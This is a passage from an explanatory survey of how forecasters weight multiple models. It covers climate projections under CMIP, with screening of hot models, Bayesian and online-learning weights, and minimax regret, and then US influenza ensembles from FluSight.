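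An earlier attempt to select models had also gone badly. In 2013 the IPCC chose five models for Arctic sea ice and projected that September ice would almost disappear between 2040 and 2060 on the highest emissions path. Later research showed that internal variability had distorted the selection. A model's ice trend over the satellite era can differ from the observed trend by chance, and selecting models by that trend has little effect on the trends they project. This weakens the case for the sea-ice weights of Knutti and colleagues, which relied partly on the trend, but not their argument against models that have almost no ice today.

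The IPCC also did not correct for shared code. In CMIP5, treating models with the same atmosphere or ocean component as a single model changed projected global warming by much less than 0.1°C, but it substantially changed how much the models seemed to agree about El Niño.

### Screening the models, or changing the question

The assessed warming is a set of global figures, so a hydrologist who needs rainfall for one river basin still has to use the output of individual models. If she averages all of CMIP6, her projection will include the models that warm too much.

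In *Climate simulations: recognize the 'hot model' problem*, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2022) proposed a simple way to screen climate models. Their screen drops any model whose sensitivity is outside the IPCC's likely range (2.5 to 4°C for equilibrium sensitivity, 1.4 to 2.2°C for transient response) and weights the rest equally. The average of the remaining models was closer to the IPCC's assessed warming than the average of the full ensemble. The screen is easy to apply, but its cutoff is abrupt, since a model with a transient response of 2.1°C gets full weight and one with 2.3°C gets none.

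Researchers can also handle hot models by organizing projections by warming level. They look at what each model shows when its own global warming reaches 2°C, whether that happens in 2035 or 2060, rather than what it shows for a fixed year such as 2050. A hot model reaches 2°C too early, but its projection of a world 2°C warmer may still be sound. The date then comes from the assessed warming, which puts 2°C at about 2043–2062 on the medium path. The IPCC used warming levels for many of its maps. RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists, approved of this because models with very high or low sensitivity could still contribute useful information.

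Comparing models at the same warming level removes their disagreement about how fast the world warms, but not their other disagreements. When the CMIP6 models on the high-emissions path reach 2°C, their change in rainfall over land still ranges from a 4.4% decrease to a 7.7% increase. The method also suits some users badly. An engineer planning a reservoir for 2060 needs projections for that year, and sea level depends on how long the warmth has lasted as well as on how warm it is.

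The main objection to dropping hot models is that a model with the wrong sensitivity can still simulate regional climate well. Sensitivity is a global number, whereas a region's rainfall also depends on its mountains, coasts and prevailing winds. In *Approaches for Using CMIP Projections in Climate Model Ensembles*, the U.S. Geological Survey (USGS) points out that CMIP6 models generally have finer grids and represent more processes well than earlier models, so excluding some of them means losing some of these improvements. The objection is stronger for rainfall than for temperature, since McDonnell and colleagues found that discounting hot models improved regional temperature projections far more widely than rainfall projections.

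### Weighting by sensitivity or by recent warming

Weighting models is a milder remedy than excluding them. In *Is your ensemble of CMIP6 models consistent with IPCC AR6?*, Humphrey, Merrifield and Knutti (2023) offer weights for whichever CMIP6 models a user has. The user supplies only the list of models and can then compute weighted averages and ranges.

Sensitivity itself can also determine the weights. Jiang, Shi and Raftery (2026), in *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models*, review a method that tries thousands of sets of weights and favors those whose weighted-average sensitivity fits the IPCC's range. With 16 CMIP6 models, every model kept a weight of roughly 0.03 to 0.08, where equal weights would be about 0.06. Weighting lowered projected end-of-century warming on the highest emissions path from about 5.5°C to about 5°C. This brought the projection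 closer to the IPCC's, as expected, since the weights were chosen to fit the IPCC's sensitivity range.

The method is called Bayesian model averaging, but it evaluates the combined average rather than each model's probability of being the true one. The average can therefore look right even when the individual models are wrong. For example, giving two-thirds of the weight to a model with a sensitivity of 2°C and one-third to a model with 5°C produces 3°C, although neither model is close to that value. In the 16-model case, however, models with sensitivities further from 3°C received less weight.

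Jiang and colleagues wanted to base the weights on measurements instead of the IPCC's judgement. For each of 37 CMIP6 models, they fitted a straight line relating global temperature to cumulative carbon dioxide emissions. They then measured how far observed temperatures from 2016–2024 departed from each model's line, after allowing for how much one year's departure carries over into the next. A model's weight is proportional to σ⁻⁹, where σ is the typical size of the remaining errors and the exponent reflects the nine years of data. A model with errors 20% larger than another's therefore gets about a fifth of the other's weight. Three models together received 30% of the total weight, and seven received almost nothing.

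The weighted average of the slopes was 0.58°C per trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with the IPCC's 0.45°C. Using a statistical forecast of emissions, Jiang and colleagues projected median warming of 2.67°C for 2100, with a 90% range of 2.12 to 3.34°C. The same calculation with the IPCC's slope gave 2.39°C, with a range of 1.73 to 3.16°C. Jiang and colleagues do not clearly state the baseline for these figures, so the difference of about 0.3°C is more informative than either number. They also report more warming than the unweighted CMIP6 models project, whereas ClimWIP, the IPCC and the sensitivity weights lowered the projection.

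There are several reasons not to read this as evidence that the IPCC's estimate is too low. The IPCC's slope describes the response to carbon dioxide alone, while the temperatures in the simulations also reflect methane, aerosols and other influences, which may make the fitted line steeper. Nine years is also a short record on which to base such uneven weights, because internal variability strongly affects temperature over a single decade. Jiang and colleagues found that their method reproduced 1961–2014 well, but modellers had already used much of that period to tune their models, and the method's forward tests ran for six years at most.

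Their comparison of uncertainties also contains a slip. They give the IPCC's 90% range for the slope as 0.27 to 0.63, which would be narrower than their own range of 0.37 to 0.79. But they also give the IPCC's standard deviation as 0.18, which implies a 90% range of about 0.15 to 0.75. Their range is about 30% narrower than that, which is consistent with their statement that the weights reduce the uncertainty.

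### The case against a single weighted projection

The economist Charles Manski thinks climate scientists should stop combining models. His *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) cites the IPCC's sentence about the lack of a robust weighting method and argues that a single combined forecast hides how little anyone knows about which model is right. In 2021, Manski, Alan Sanstad and Stephen DeCanio proposed that policymakers keep every credible model and choose the policy that minimizes the worst possible mistake.

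Manski explains the rule, called minimax regret, in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026). A policy's regret under a given model is how much worse it would do than the best policy if that model were right. The planner finds each policy's largest regret across all the models and picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

Suppose there are two credible models, one cool and one hot, and two policies. The costs below are invented. Each is a percentage of world output and includes both the expense of cutting emissions and the damage from warming.

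| Policy | If the cool model is right | If the hot model is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate cuts | cost 3, regret 0 | cost 10, regret 3 | 3 |
| Deep cuts | cost 5, regret 2 | cost 7, regret 0 | 2 |

Under this rule, the planner chooses deep cuts, but the rule does not always lead to the option with the better worst case. If deep cuts cost 9 under the hot model instead of 7, they would still have the better worst case, 9 against 10. But the largest regret of moderate cuts would fall to 1, so a planner using minimax regret would choose them. The planner might also be able to compromise. If costs change in proportion, going 60% of the way from moderate to deep cuts limits the regret to 1.2 under either model, using the costs in the table.

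Manski and his co-authors applied the rule to a model that compares the cost of cutting emissions with the damage from climate change. In a second paper, they also accounted for disagreement about how much weight to give future generations.

One objection to minimax regret is that users need probabilities. In the table, deep cuts have the lower expected cost only if the hot model has more than a 40% chance of being right. If evidence from ancient climates and measured warming reduced that chance to 5%, moderate cuts would cost 3.35 on average and deep cuts 5.10, yet a planner using minimax regret would still choose deep cuts. Manski accepts that a planner with credible probabilities can maximize expected welfare instead, but he doubts that such probabilities exist for climate models.

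Manski's rule does not avoid the problem of the hot models, either. Someone must still decide which models are credible, and in the example, dropping the hot model reverses the choice of policy. Dropping a model is the same as giving it a weight of zero, and any model that is kept can determine the result, however unlikely that model is. His criticism applies more strongly to single-number projections than to the IPCC's estimate, which has a range with a stated probability. His approach makes most sense for quantities such as regional rainfall, where the IPCC found no robust way to narrow the range.

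### CMIP7 and the next assessment

Climate scientists still had no general rule for weighting models in 2026. In *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP*, Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla and colleagues (2026) offer advice with CMIP7 in view. They count more than 84 models from at least 43 institutes in the CMIP collection. They say universal guidelines may be impossible because the right choice of models and weights depends so much on the research question. They still ask researchers to report how all the available models perform before ranking or weighting any of them, and to be open about their criteria.

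CMIP7 has automated model evaluation but not model weighting. Its Rapid Evaluation Framework compares a model with observations as soon as the modelling centre publishes the output. *ClimateBench v2.0* notes that this work concentrates on how well models simulate the past, not on weights for their projections.

*ClimateBench v2.0* proposes its own tests. It accepts any sensitivity between 1 and 7°C, a deliberately wide range meant only to exclude broken models. A stricter test is whether a model's warming since 2014 is consistent with measurements, which the builders of CMIP6 models did not have when they tuned them. In an idealized experiment that treated one model's output as the truth, adding the years 2015–2025 cut the variance of projected warming for 2050 by about half. But a single figure for global warming can only show that some models are inconsistent with the record, not reliably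 rank the others, so *ClimateBench v2.0* does not use it to weight models. The test will be less demanding for newer models, whose builders can tune them to the same decade.

The IPCC's seventh assessment, now in preparation, will draw on CMIP7. The IPCC could repeat its 2021 method for global temperature, because that method needs only measured warming, an assessed range for climate sensitivity and an emulator. There is still no generally accepted method for regional rainfall.

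## Global temperature: weights updated as each year is observed

ClimWIP and similar schemes set their weights once, using the whole observed record. A few researchers have revised the weights on climate models every year, after comparing each model's forecast with the temperature that followed. Their methods come from online learning, a branch of computer science that studies repeated prediction in which each outcome is known before the next prediction is made.

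### The weighting rule

All the models start with the same weight. After each year, the forecaster works out each model's loss, such as its squared error, and multiplies the model's weight by exp(−η × loss). The learning rate, η, sets how strongly the weights react. The forecaster then rescales the weights to add up to one. Here are two years for three models, with η = 1:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
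|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Loss in year 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Multiply by | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Weight after year 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Loss in year 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Multiply by | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Weight after year 2 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

The order of the years does not affect the final weights, which depend only on the models' total losses of 0.7, 0.4 and 1.0. With a learning rate of 10, the same losses would give model B a weight of 0.95.

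### What the rule guarantees

The attraction of this rule is a guarantee that needs no assumptions about how the climate behaves. It requires losses between 0 and 1 and a convex loss, meaning that the loss of an averaged forecast is never larger than the average of the models' losses. Squared error is convex. For N models and T years, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, prove that the combination's total loss exceeds that of the best single model by at most

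ln N/η + ηT/8.

The proof uses the sum of the weights before rescaling, which starts at N. Each year, the sum is multiplied by at most exp(−ηℓ + η²/8), where ℓ is the combination's loss that year. If the combination's total loss is large, the sum therefore becomes very small, but it can't be smaller than the best model's weight, exp(−ηL), where L is that model's total loss. Comparing these upper and lower bounds on the sum gives the formula.

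The best learning rate is √(8 ln N/T), which reduces the limit to √(T ln N/2). For 20 models and 100 years, the rate is 0.49 and the limit is about 12, or 0.12 a year. The yearly limit falls slowly with the length of the record, from 0.24 for 25 years to 0.06 for 400. Choosing this rate requires knowing T in advance. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (Chernov, 2010) shows that a forecaster who doesn't know T can lower the rate over time and keep the excess below √(T ln N), or about 17 in this example.

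### When the best model changes

Because the rule counts the losses from all past years equally, the weights can be slow to shift when a different model becomes the best. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.1 a year for 50 years and model B has a loss of 0.3, and then their losses swap. With η = 1, B's weight has fallen to 0.00005 by the time of the swap, and B needs another 50 years to match A's weight.

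The usual remedy is called fixed share. After each update, the forecaster takes a small fraction of every model's weight and divides the total collected equally among all the models. If the fraction is 1%, B's weight never falls below about 0.026, and B overtakes A 16 years after the swap.

The guarantee then compares the forecaster with the best pair of models, one used before a change and the other after it. *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2012) gives a formula for the limit. With 20 models and 100 years, a well-tuned forecaster's total loss is at most 28 above that pair's. The limit is larger than 12 because the forecaster must find both models and the date of the change.

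### Twenty models from 1900 to 2008

*Tracking Climate Models* (Monteleoni, Schmidt and Saroha, 2010) applied this idea to global temperature, using one run from each of 20 CMIP3 models and NASA's temperature record for 1900–2008. Its method, Learn-α, runs many copies of fixed share, each with a different sharing fraction, and weights the copies by their past losses. Each year's forecast used only observations from earlier years.

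| Forecast | Average squared error (°C²) |
|---|---|
| Best model, chosen in hindsight | 0.0112 |
| Learn-α | 0.0119 |
| Plain average | 0.0132 |
| Median | 0.0136 |
| Linear regression on all past years | 0.0158 |
| Worst model | 0.0726 |

Learn-α beat the plain average in 82 of the 109 years and reduced the average squared error by 10%. The typical error fell from 0.115 to 0.109°C. Regression was at a disadvantage because it had to fit 20 coefficients to a short record, and it could not make any forecast for the first 20 years.

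The guarantee is of little use here because it allows an excess loss of 0.12 a year, about ten times the best model's loss, and even the plain average stays well within that. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues note that the second term of the limit disappears for a class of losses that includes squared error over a bounded range. If all the temperatures lie within a range of 1°C, a learning rate of 0.5 then keeps the total excess below 2 ln N, which is about 6 for 20 models. Averaged over 109 years, that is still 0.055 a year, five times the best model's loss.

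There was also little need to share weight between models. By 2008, the copy of fixed share with the most weight was the one that shared the smallest fraction, 0.0046, which corresponds to the best model changing once every 217 years. The record therefore contains little evidence that the best model changed at all.

*Tracking climate models* (Monteleoni, Schmidt and colleagues, 2011), a journal version, added forecasts for Africa, Europe and North America, where the method consistently beat the plain average. *Global Climate Model Tracking Using Geospatial Neighborhoods* (McQuade and Monteleoni, 2012) then made a region's weights depend partly on how well the models were doing in neighbouring regions, which improved the results further.

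### Tracking the observations instead of the best model

Exponential weighting is designed to match the best single model, but a good combination can be more accurate. Strobach and Bel illustrate this with two models, one that always forecasts 0 and another that always forecasts 1, when the true value is always 0.7. Exponential weighting eventually puts all the weight on the second model, which has an error of 0.3. Weights of 0.3 on the first model and 0.7 on the second would give no error.

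Another rule finds those weights by replacing each model's own loss with the slope of the combination's loss, 2 × (combined forecast − outcome) × the model's forecast. Starting from equal weights, the combination forecasts 0.5, which is too low, so the slope is 0 for the first model and −0.4 for the second. The second model gains weight until the combination reaches 0.7, where both slopes are zero and the weights stop changing. Like the ensemble performance weighting of Grusdt and colleagues, this rule scores the combined forecast rather than each model separately.

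Strobach and Bel (2015), in *Improvement of climate predictions and reduction of their uncertainties using learning algorithms*, compared both rules with Learn-α. They used eight CMIP5 models, started from observed conditions, to forecast monthly temperature at every point on a global grid. They updated the weights during 1981–2001, then froze them and tested the forecasts on 2001–2011. They repeated the test with climatology, the average for each calendar month in the training period, as a ninth model. The table gives typical errors and the spread of the weighted models, in °C.

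| Combination | Error, 8 models | Spread, 8 models | Error, with climatology | Spread, with climatology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.390 | 1.593 | 1.337 | 1.552 |
| Learn-α | 1.372 | 1.078 | 1.180 | 0.836 |
| Exponential weights | 1.316 | 1.242 | 1.187 | 0.118 |
| Slope rule | 1.297 | 1.381 | 1.156 | 0.953 |

With the eight models alone, the slope rule reduced the error by 7%, although elsewhere the paper gives the rule's error as 1.373°C, which would make the reduction about 1%. Using only the highest-weighted model at each point was much worse than the plain average, with an error of at least 1.568°C.

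However, climatology alone had an error of 1.188°C, lower than that of any combination of the eight models. The slope rule beat climatology only after climatology was added to the ensemble, and then by 2.7%. Weighting also helped far more with climatology included, reducing the plain average's error by 14%, because one member was now much better than the others.

Following the best model can understate the uncertainty. With climatology included, exponential weighting put nearly all the weight on one model at most points. The resulting spread was only 0.118°C, while the typical forecast error was ten times as large. Strobach and Bel acknowledge that this spread does not represent the real uncertainty. The slope rule's spread was much closer to its error.

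Learn-α, which adapts fastest, did worse than the slope rule. Strobach and Bel infer that changes in which model is best do not matter much over a decade. This inference is consistent with the tiny sharing fraction in the 1900–2008 record.

### Much narrower ranges for 2100

*Learning algorithms allow for improved reliability and accuracy of global mean surface temperature projections* (Strobach and Bel, 2020) extended the slope rule to the end of the century, using CMIP5 projections. It replaced annual temperatures with averages over the previous 20 years to reduce the influence of El Niño and other chance variation. After training on values for 1967–2001, the weighted average had a typical error of 0.034°C in 2002–2016, compared with 0.094°C for the plain average.

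That test is easier than it looks because the test values overlap with the training data. The value for 2002 is the average of 1983–2002, so it shares 19 of its 20 years with the last training value. Even the value for 2016 includes five years from the training period. Strobach and Bel note that, for weights trained up to 2016, the first fully independent value will be the one for 2036.

They also recalibrated the spread at each confidence level, multiplying it by one factor above the central projection and another below. They chose the factors so that the ranges would have contained the right share of past observations. The 90% ranges for future warming were 68% to 78% narrower than those from the plain average and its spread, whereas ClimWIP had narrowed its 90% range by only 30%.

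Nearly all of this narrowing came from the recalibration, since the learned weights left the models' spread about the same as equal weights did. The factors are based on 50 overlapping values from 1948–2016, which amount to fewer than four separate 20-year periods. That is very little evidence for a 90% range. The method also depends on the ratio of error to spread staying constant until 2100.

Strobach and Bel ran perfect-model tests for 2040–2099, in which the method reduced the errors and narrowed the ranges. By their main measure, the ranges were significantly more reliable on only one of four emissions paths. They never used the two warmest or two coldest models as the stand-in for reality, because a weighted average cannot fall outside the range of the models it combines. This left out the cases most likely to reveal that a range is too narrow. In the European test by O'Reilly and colleagues,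 models more sensitive than those in the ensemble caused most of the overconfidence.

### Why yearly scores say little about 2100

The guarantee for exponential weights requires each outcome to be observed before the next forecast is due. *Online Learning with Optimism and Delay* (2021) notes that Monteleoni's method and its regional extension both depend on such prompt feedback. A forecaster who predicts 20 years ahead has to wait 20 years to score each forecast. One solution is to keep 20 separate sets of weights and update each every 20 years, but each set then receives only five updates in a century. With 20 models and losses of at most 1, the guaranteed limit rises from 0.12 to 0.55 a year, and to 0.87 for forecasts 50 years ahead.

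Monteleoni and colleagues also tested Learn-α up to 2098, treating one model's output as the real climate and the other 19 models as the ensemble. Learn-α beat the plain average in 75% to 90% of the years. But the researchers gave it a pseudo-observation every year, so its forecast for 2098 relied on the "observed" temperature of 2097. The test therefore measures forecasts one year ahead in a warmer climate, not a projection for 2098 made today, and the researchers say that their method still needs true observations. They did not compare it with repeating the previous year's temperature, an obvious baseline for forecasts one year ahead.

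Even with prompt feedback, yearly scores can favor the wrong models. A climate model's El Niño years do not coincide with the real ones, except by chance. Suppose chance variation has a standard deviation of 0.1°C both in the real climate and in each model run. A single run of a perfect model would then have an average squared error of 0.02. A model that warms by 0.25°C a decade when the true rate is 0.20°C would be 0.4°C too warm by year 80, but over the first ten years its average squared error would be only about 0.001 higher than the perfect model's. With so small a difference, a few lucky years could easily put the faulty model ahead.

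Averaging 20 perfect but unsynchronized runs would reduce the squared error from 0.02 to 0.0105, which helps explain why the plain average is hard to beat in such a test.

Online learning is better suited to forecasts whose outcomes are known soon. *A new approach to extended-range multimodel forecasting* used it to forecast electricity demand and wind power in European countries up to five weeks ahead, and improved probabilistic skill by 5% to 15% over standard combinations. Some newer work on long-range warming doesn't use weights. *Machine learning reduces uncertainty in Earth System Models*, from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, describes a transfer learning method that the centre developed with partners. The system learns first from climate simulations and then adjusts to real observations. The method narrows the projected range of warming, but it too must assume that the past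 shows how the models will err in the future.

### Checking old projections against later temperatures

Some climate projections are now old enough to check directly. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compares models published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. The modellers could not have tuned their models to those temperatures.

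A projection can fail because the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases or because the modellers assumed the wrong emissions. Only the first is an error in the model's physics. Hausfather and colleagues therefore compared projected and observed warming both over time and per unit of forcing, which is the extra heating from greenhouse gases and other outside influences.

Suppose a model projected 1.0°C of warming from an increase in forcing of 2.0 watts per square metre, but forcing rose by only 1.5 watts and the world warmed by 0.75°C. The projection was a third too high because the assumed forcing was too high, but the model's response of 0.5°C per watt was correct. A second model, with a response of only 0.4°C per watt, would have projected about 0.75°C if it had been run with a forcing increase of 1.9 watts. Weighting the two models by their temperature errors alone would favor the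 second, even though its response is too low.

Hausfather and colleagues found that most of the projections were consistent with observed warming, and that the number rose to 14 of 17 after they adjusted for differences in forcing. The adjustment depends on estimates of past forcing, which are uncertain, particularly for aerosol pollution. RealClimate concluded that the result should increase confidence that current models are right "for mostly the right reasons", but noted that real uncertainty about climate sensitivity remains.

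This is good evidence that climate models can project global warming decades ahead, but because most models pass this test, it gives little help in choosing weights.

The comparison also predates the heat of the mid-2020s. According to CMCC, 2024 was the hottest year on record and the first more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. One year cannot show that the projections were too low, because they describe warming over decades and El Niño can raise the temperature of a single year. Checks that include these years have to use updated estimates of forcing, or a change in pollution could look like an error in the models.

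## Influenza in the United States before 2020: weights learned season by season

Influenza is much better suited to learned weights than the climate of 2100, because forecasters can score a prediction of next week's influenza within a few weeks and nearly every winter brings a new epidemic. Most of the evidence comes from FluSight, a forecasting challenge that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) launched for the 2013/14 season. According to the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, many influenza models existed by then, but most teams published their results months or years after the fact, and they forecast different quantities and measured accuracy in different ways.

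### Seventy-seven forecasts a week

FluSight teams forecast the percentage of doctor's visits in which the patient has an influenza-like illness, meaning a fever above 100°F with a cough or sore throat. The CDC publishes this figure every week for the whole country and for ten regions. For each of these 11 areas, teams forecast seven targets:

- the percentage one, two, three and four weeks ahead
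- the week the season starts, which is the first of three consecutive weeks at or above the area's baseline
- the week of the peak
- the percentage at the peak

Each forecast is a list of probabilities, one for every possible week or for every step of 0.1 percentage points.

Teams count weeks ahead from the newest data, which are about two weeks old. A one-week-ahead forecast describes last week, and a two-week-ahead forecast describes the current week. Only three- and four-week-ahead forecasts cover future weeks, and they are harder. In *A collaborative multiyear, multimodel assessment of seasonal influenza forecasting*, Reich, Brooks and colleagues compared 22 models over seven seasons with a baseline that repeated the historical average. Fifteen of the models beat the baseline in at least six seasons when forecasting one week ahead, but only seven did so at four weeks ahead.

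### The log score

The log score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is 0 for a perfect forecast and negative for any other. The CDC used a more lenient version that also counted the probability given to the weeks just before and after the correct one, or to percentages within 0.5 points of the correct value. In an example from *Dynamic Bayesian Influenza Forecasting in the United States with Hierarchical Discrepancy* (2017), a team assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 to a peak in weeks 19, 20 and 21, and the peak comes in week 20. The CDC's score is ln(0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2) = −0.51, while the ordinary log score is ln(0.3) = −1.20.

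Reich, McGowan and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts*, turn the average log score back into a probability by taking its exponential. The result, which they call the forecast score, is the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to outcomes the CDC counted as correct. A model that gave 0.8 to one outcome and 0.2 to another has a forecast score of 0.4, below the ordinary average of 0.5, because the logarithm penalizes low probabilities heavily.

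Counting near misses makes the score improper. In *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score used in the FluSight competitions*, Bracher (2019) imagines a forecaster who considers weeks 3, 4 and 5 equally likely for the peak. If she reports this honestly, her expected score is −0.27. If she claims to be certain of week 4, her expected score is a perfect 0, because every outcome she considers possible is within a week of it. Bracher then altered one team's real forecasts for 2016/17 in this way, and their average scores improved for all seven targets. For one-week-ahead forecasts, the forecast score rose from 0.74 to 0.83, although the altered forecasts had many spikes and gaps and would have been of little use to a health department.

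Bracher doubts that anyone exploited this deliberately, but a team that tunes its model to the CDC's score could do so by accident. Reich and colleagues say that nobody altered the forecasts they combined, and that teams had tuned most of the models to the ordinary log score. But they trained the weights on the CDC's version, which could favor overconfident models.

### How the FluSight Network learned its weights

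The CDC had been combining all the submitted models in a plain average, which was one of the top performers in both 2015/16 and 2016/17. In March 2017 a group of forecasters formed the FluSight Network to try to beat it with trained weights. Four teams contributed 21 component models. Seven simulated how the disease spreads, two repeated historical averages, and most of the others were statistical. The teams produced forecasts for the seven seasons from 2010/11 to 2016/17, using only the data available at the time where possible.

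Choosing the model with the best overall record would have been risky, because ten other models beat it in at least one season.

The Network combined the models in a linear pool, with the weights that gave the highest average score on past outcomes. It found these weights with the expectation-maximization algorithm, which improves them in repeated steps. For each past outcome, the algorithm multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave that outcome, then divides the product by the sum of all the models' products. The model's new weight is the average of these results over all the outcomes.

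Here is one step for two models that both start with a weight of 0.5:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability from model A | 0.6 | 0.3 | |
| Probability from model B | 0.2 | 0.3 | |
| Model A's share of credit | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| Model B's share of credit | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 |

The next step starts from the new weights and raises model A's weight to 0.73. With only these two outcomes, A's weight would approach 1 as the steps repeat, because A gave both outcomes at least as high a probability as B did.

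If the models had instead given the second outcome probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, A's shares would be 0.75 and 0.25, and both weights would stay at 0.5. Each model alone would have a forecast score of 0.24, while the equally weighted pool would score 0.28. The algorithm thus gives weight to models that do well where others do badly. McAndrew and Reich show that it always reaches the best weights for the past data, whatever the starting weights.

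A model's weight does not measure its accuracy. The most accurate of the 21 models combined other models from the same team at Carnegie Mellon University. It received no weight because the pool could use those models directly.

### How detailed should the weights be?

Reich and colleagues compared five weighting schemes, which they had specified before seeing any results. They scored the schemes on each season using weights trained on the other six seasons.

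| Weights differ by | Weights to estimate | Forecast score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (equal weights) | 0 | lower than the others |
| Model | 20 | 0.400 |
| Model and type of target | 40 | 0.406 |
| Model and target | 140 | 0.404 |
| Model, target and region | 1,540 | 0.400 |

The best scheme used one set of weights for the four weekly targets and another for the three seasonal ones. Its lead was slim, and the most detailed scheme did no better than one with 20 weights. The likely reason is a shortage of data, since six training seasons contain only six peak weeks for any one region from which to set 20 weights. Combining the 11 areas and the three seasonal targets gives 198 outcomes, although many are related.

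For the weekly targets, one Carnegie Mellon model received a weight of 0.42, and only eight models received more than 0.001. For the seasonal targets, six models shared nearly all the weight, with between 0.11 and 0.26 each.

### The severe season of 2017/18

The Network fixed these weights before the 2017/18 season and submitted its combined forecast to the CDC every week. The season was one of the largest on record, and in some regions the peak was more than 20% higher than any seen before. The Network was therefore using the weights in conditions unlike those they had been trained on.

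The weighted pool had a forecast score of 0.337, compared with 0.321 for the CDC's plain average, and beat all 21 of its component models. It came second of 29 entries, behind a combination of forecasts made by human judgment. The CDC then adopted the Network's forecast as its main one for 2018/19.

The 5% advantage over the CDC's average could reflect the choice of models as well as the weights, because the CDC averaged 28 models, more than two-thirds of which were not in the Network's pool. Reich and colleagues say the weighted pool also beat an equal-weight pool of the same 21 models, which is a fairer comparison. The real-time result still covers only one season, and the 11 areas shared much the same epidemic.

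The weighted pool was also more consistent. Reich and colleagues compared it with the CDC's average and the best model from each of the four teams, across all 77 combinations of target and area. The pool was the only one of the six that never came last, and it came second to last only twice.

It was much less useful for predicting how bad the season would get. Four to six weeks before the peak, it gave a probability of only 0.05 or 0.06 to the eventual peak percentage and values close to it. That probability was above 0.70 from the peak week on, but by then the worst of the season had already reached hospitals. Weekly forecasts have a similar weakness. According to *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*, those in the 2015/16 challenge were least accurate around the peak, when health officials probably need them most.

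### Weights that depend on the week of the season

The Network's weights stayed the same from November to May. Ray and Reich tested whether conditional weights would do better, using three models to forecast the start, peak week and peak size of the season. The first model used only historical averages, the second matched recent weeks to similar past periods, and the third was a standard time-series model. Ray and Reich trained the weights on 14 seasons and tested them on the next five, using the ordinary log score.

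The method gives each model a score that depends on circumstances, then converts the scores into weights by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the historical model has a score of 1 early in the season and the other two have 0, the weights are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The scores come from many small decision trees, each of which adds or subtracts a little depending on, for example, whether the season has passed a certain week. For the country as a whole, the historical model's weight fell as the season went on, while the time-series model's weight rose.

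The extra flexibility did not improve average accuracy. A simpler scheme, with fixed weights for each region and target, had the highest average score. Both this scheme and one whose weights varied only with the week narrowly beat equal weights, but neither differed significantly from the two better single models. Letting the weights also depend on the models' uncertainty or the current level of illness added little. Penalties that kept the weights from changing abruptly or becoming extreme improved both the average and the worst results.

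The advantage of varying the weights was consistency. Ray and Reich compared each method with the median method for every combination of target, area and season, and looked at each method's worst shortfall. The combination with weights that varied by week had a smaller worst shortfall than any of the three models, and the one with fixed weights had a smaller worst shortfall than two of them. The week-based combination also seemed more consistent than the other combinations, but whether that difference was significant depended on the measure. Ray and Reich made these comparisons after seeing the results and had only five test seasons, so they ask for confirmation with other data.

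### Weights that start equal and change every week

Unlike fixed and conditional weights, dynamic weights can start without a record of past seasons. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* (2018) describes an adaptively weighted combination that Brooks, Farrow and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon built from their own methods. McAndrew and Reich later applied the idea to the Network's 21 models, starting every season with equal weights. They could use only the four weekly targets, because nobody knows the peak for certain until the season is over.

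Their pull towards equality mixes each model's share of the credit with an equal share:

weight = (credit share + ρ/M) / (1 + ρ),

where M is the number of models and ρ sets the strength of the pull. They chose ρ = 0.08 because it worked best in 2010/11, a season they left out of the test. With 21 models, one that earned half the credit would get a weight of 0.47, and one that earned none would keep 0.004. In 2017/18 the model that finished with the most weight rose from about 5% to 46%.

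The table shows how much the average log score improved over equal weights in each season, and how the weekly weights compared with fixed weights trained on all earlier seasons.

| Season | Gain over equal weights | Gain over fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2011/12 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 2012/13 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 2013/14 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 2014/15 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 2015/16 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| 2016/17 | 0.11 | −0.04 |
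| 2017/18 | 0.21 | −0.01 |

A gain of 0.06 means that the geometric mean of the probability given to the outcome was about 6% higher, and a gain of 0.21 means about 23% higher. Weekly weights beat equal weights in every season and every area, and for all four weekly targets. The gain shrank from 0.16 one week ahead to 0.09 four weeks ahead. These figures are not comparable with the Network's 5% advantage in 2017/18, because that result used the CDC's score, which allows for small errors, and also included the seasonal targets.

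None of the differences from fixed weights was statistically significant. The fixed weights did better at the start of each season, when there was little data for setting the weekly weights, but the weekly weights caught up within about ten weeks. McAndrew and Reich suggest starting the season with the fixed weights instead of equal ones, which would combine the fixed weights' early advantage with weekly updating.

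Without the pull towards equality, almost all the weight swung between one model and another. In the 2021 version of the paper, *Adaptively stacking ensembles for influenza forecasting*, McAndrew and Reich report that weights without the pull gained only 0.03 to 0.11 over equal weights, and that few of these gains were significant. A pull of 20%, stronger than the best value, still did better than none. (This version gives the 0.06 to 0.21 range for the 20% pull, whereas the earlier one gives it for the 8% pull.) A small pull also improved the fixed weights.

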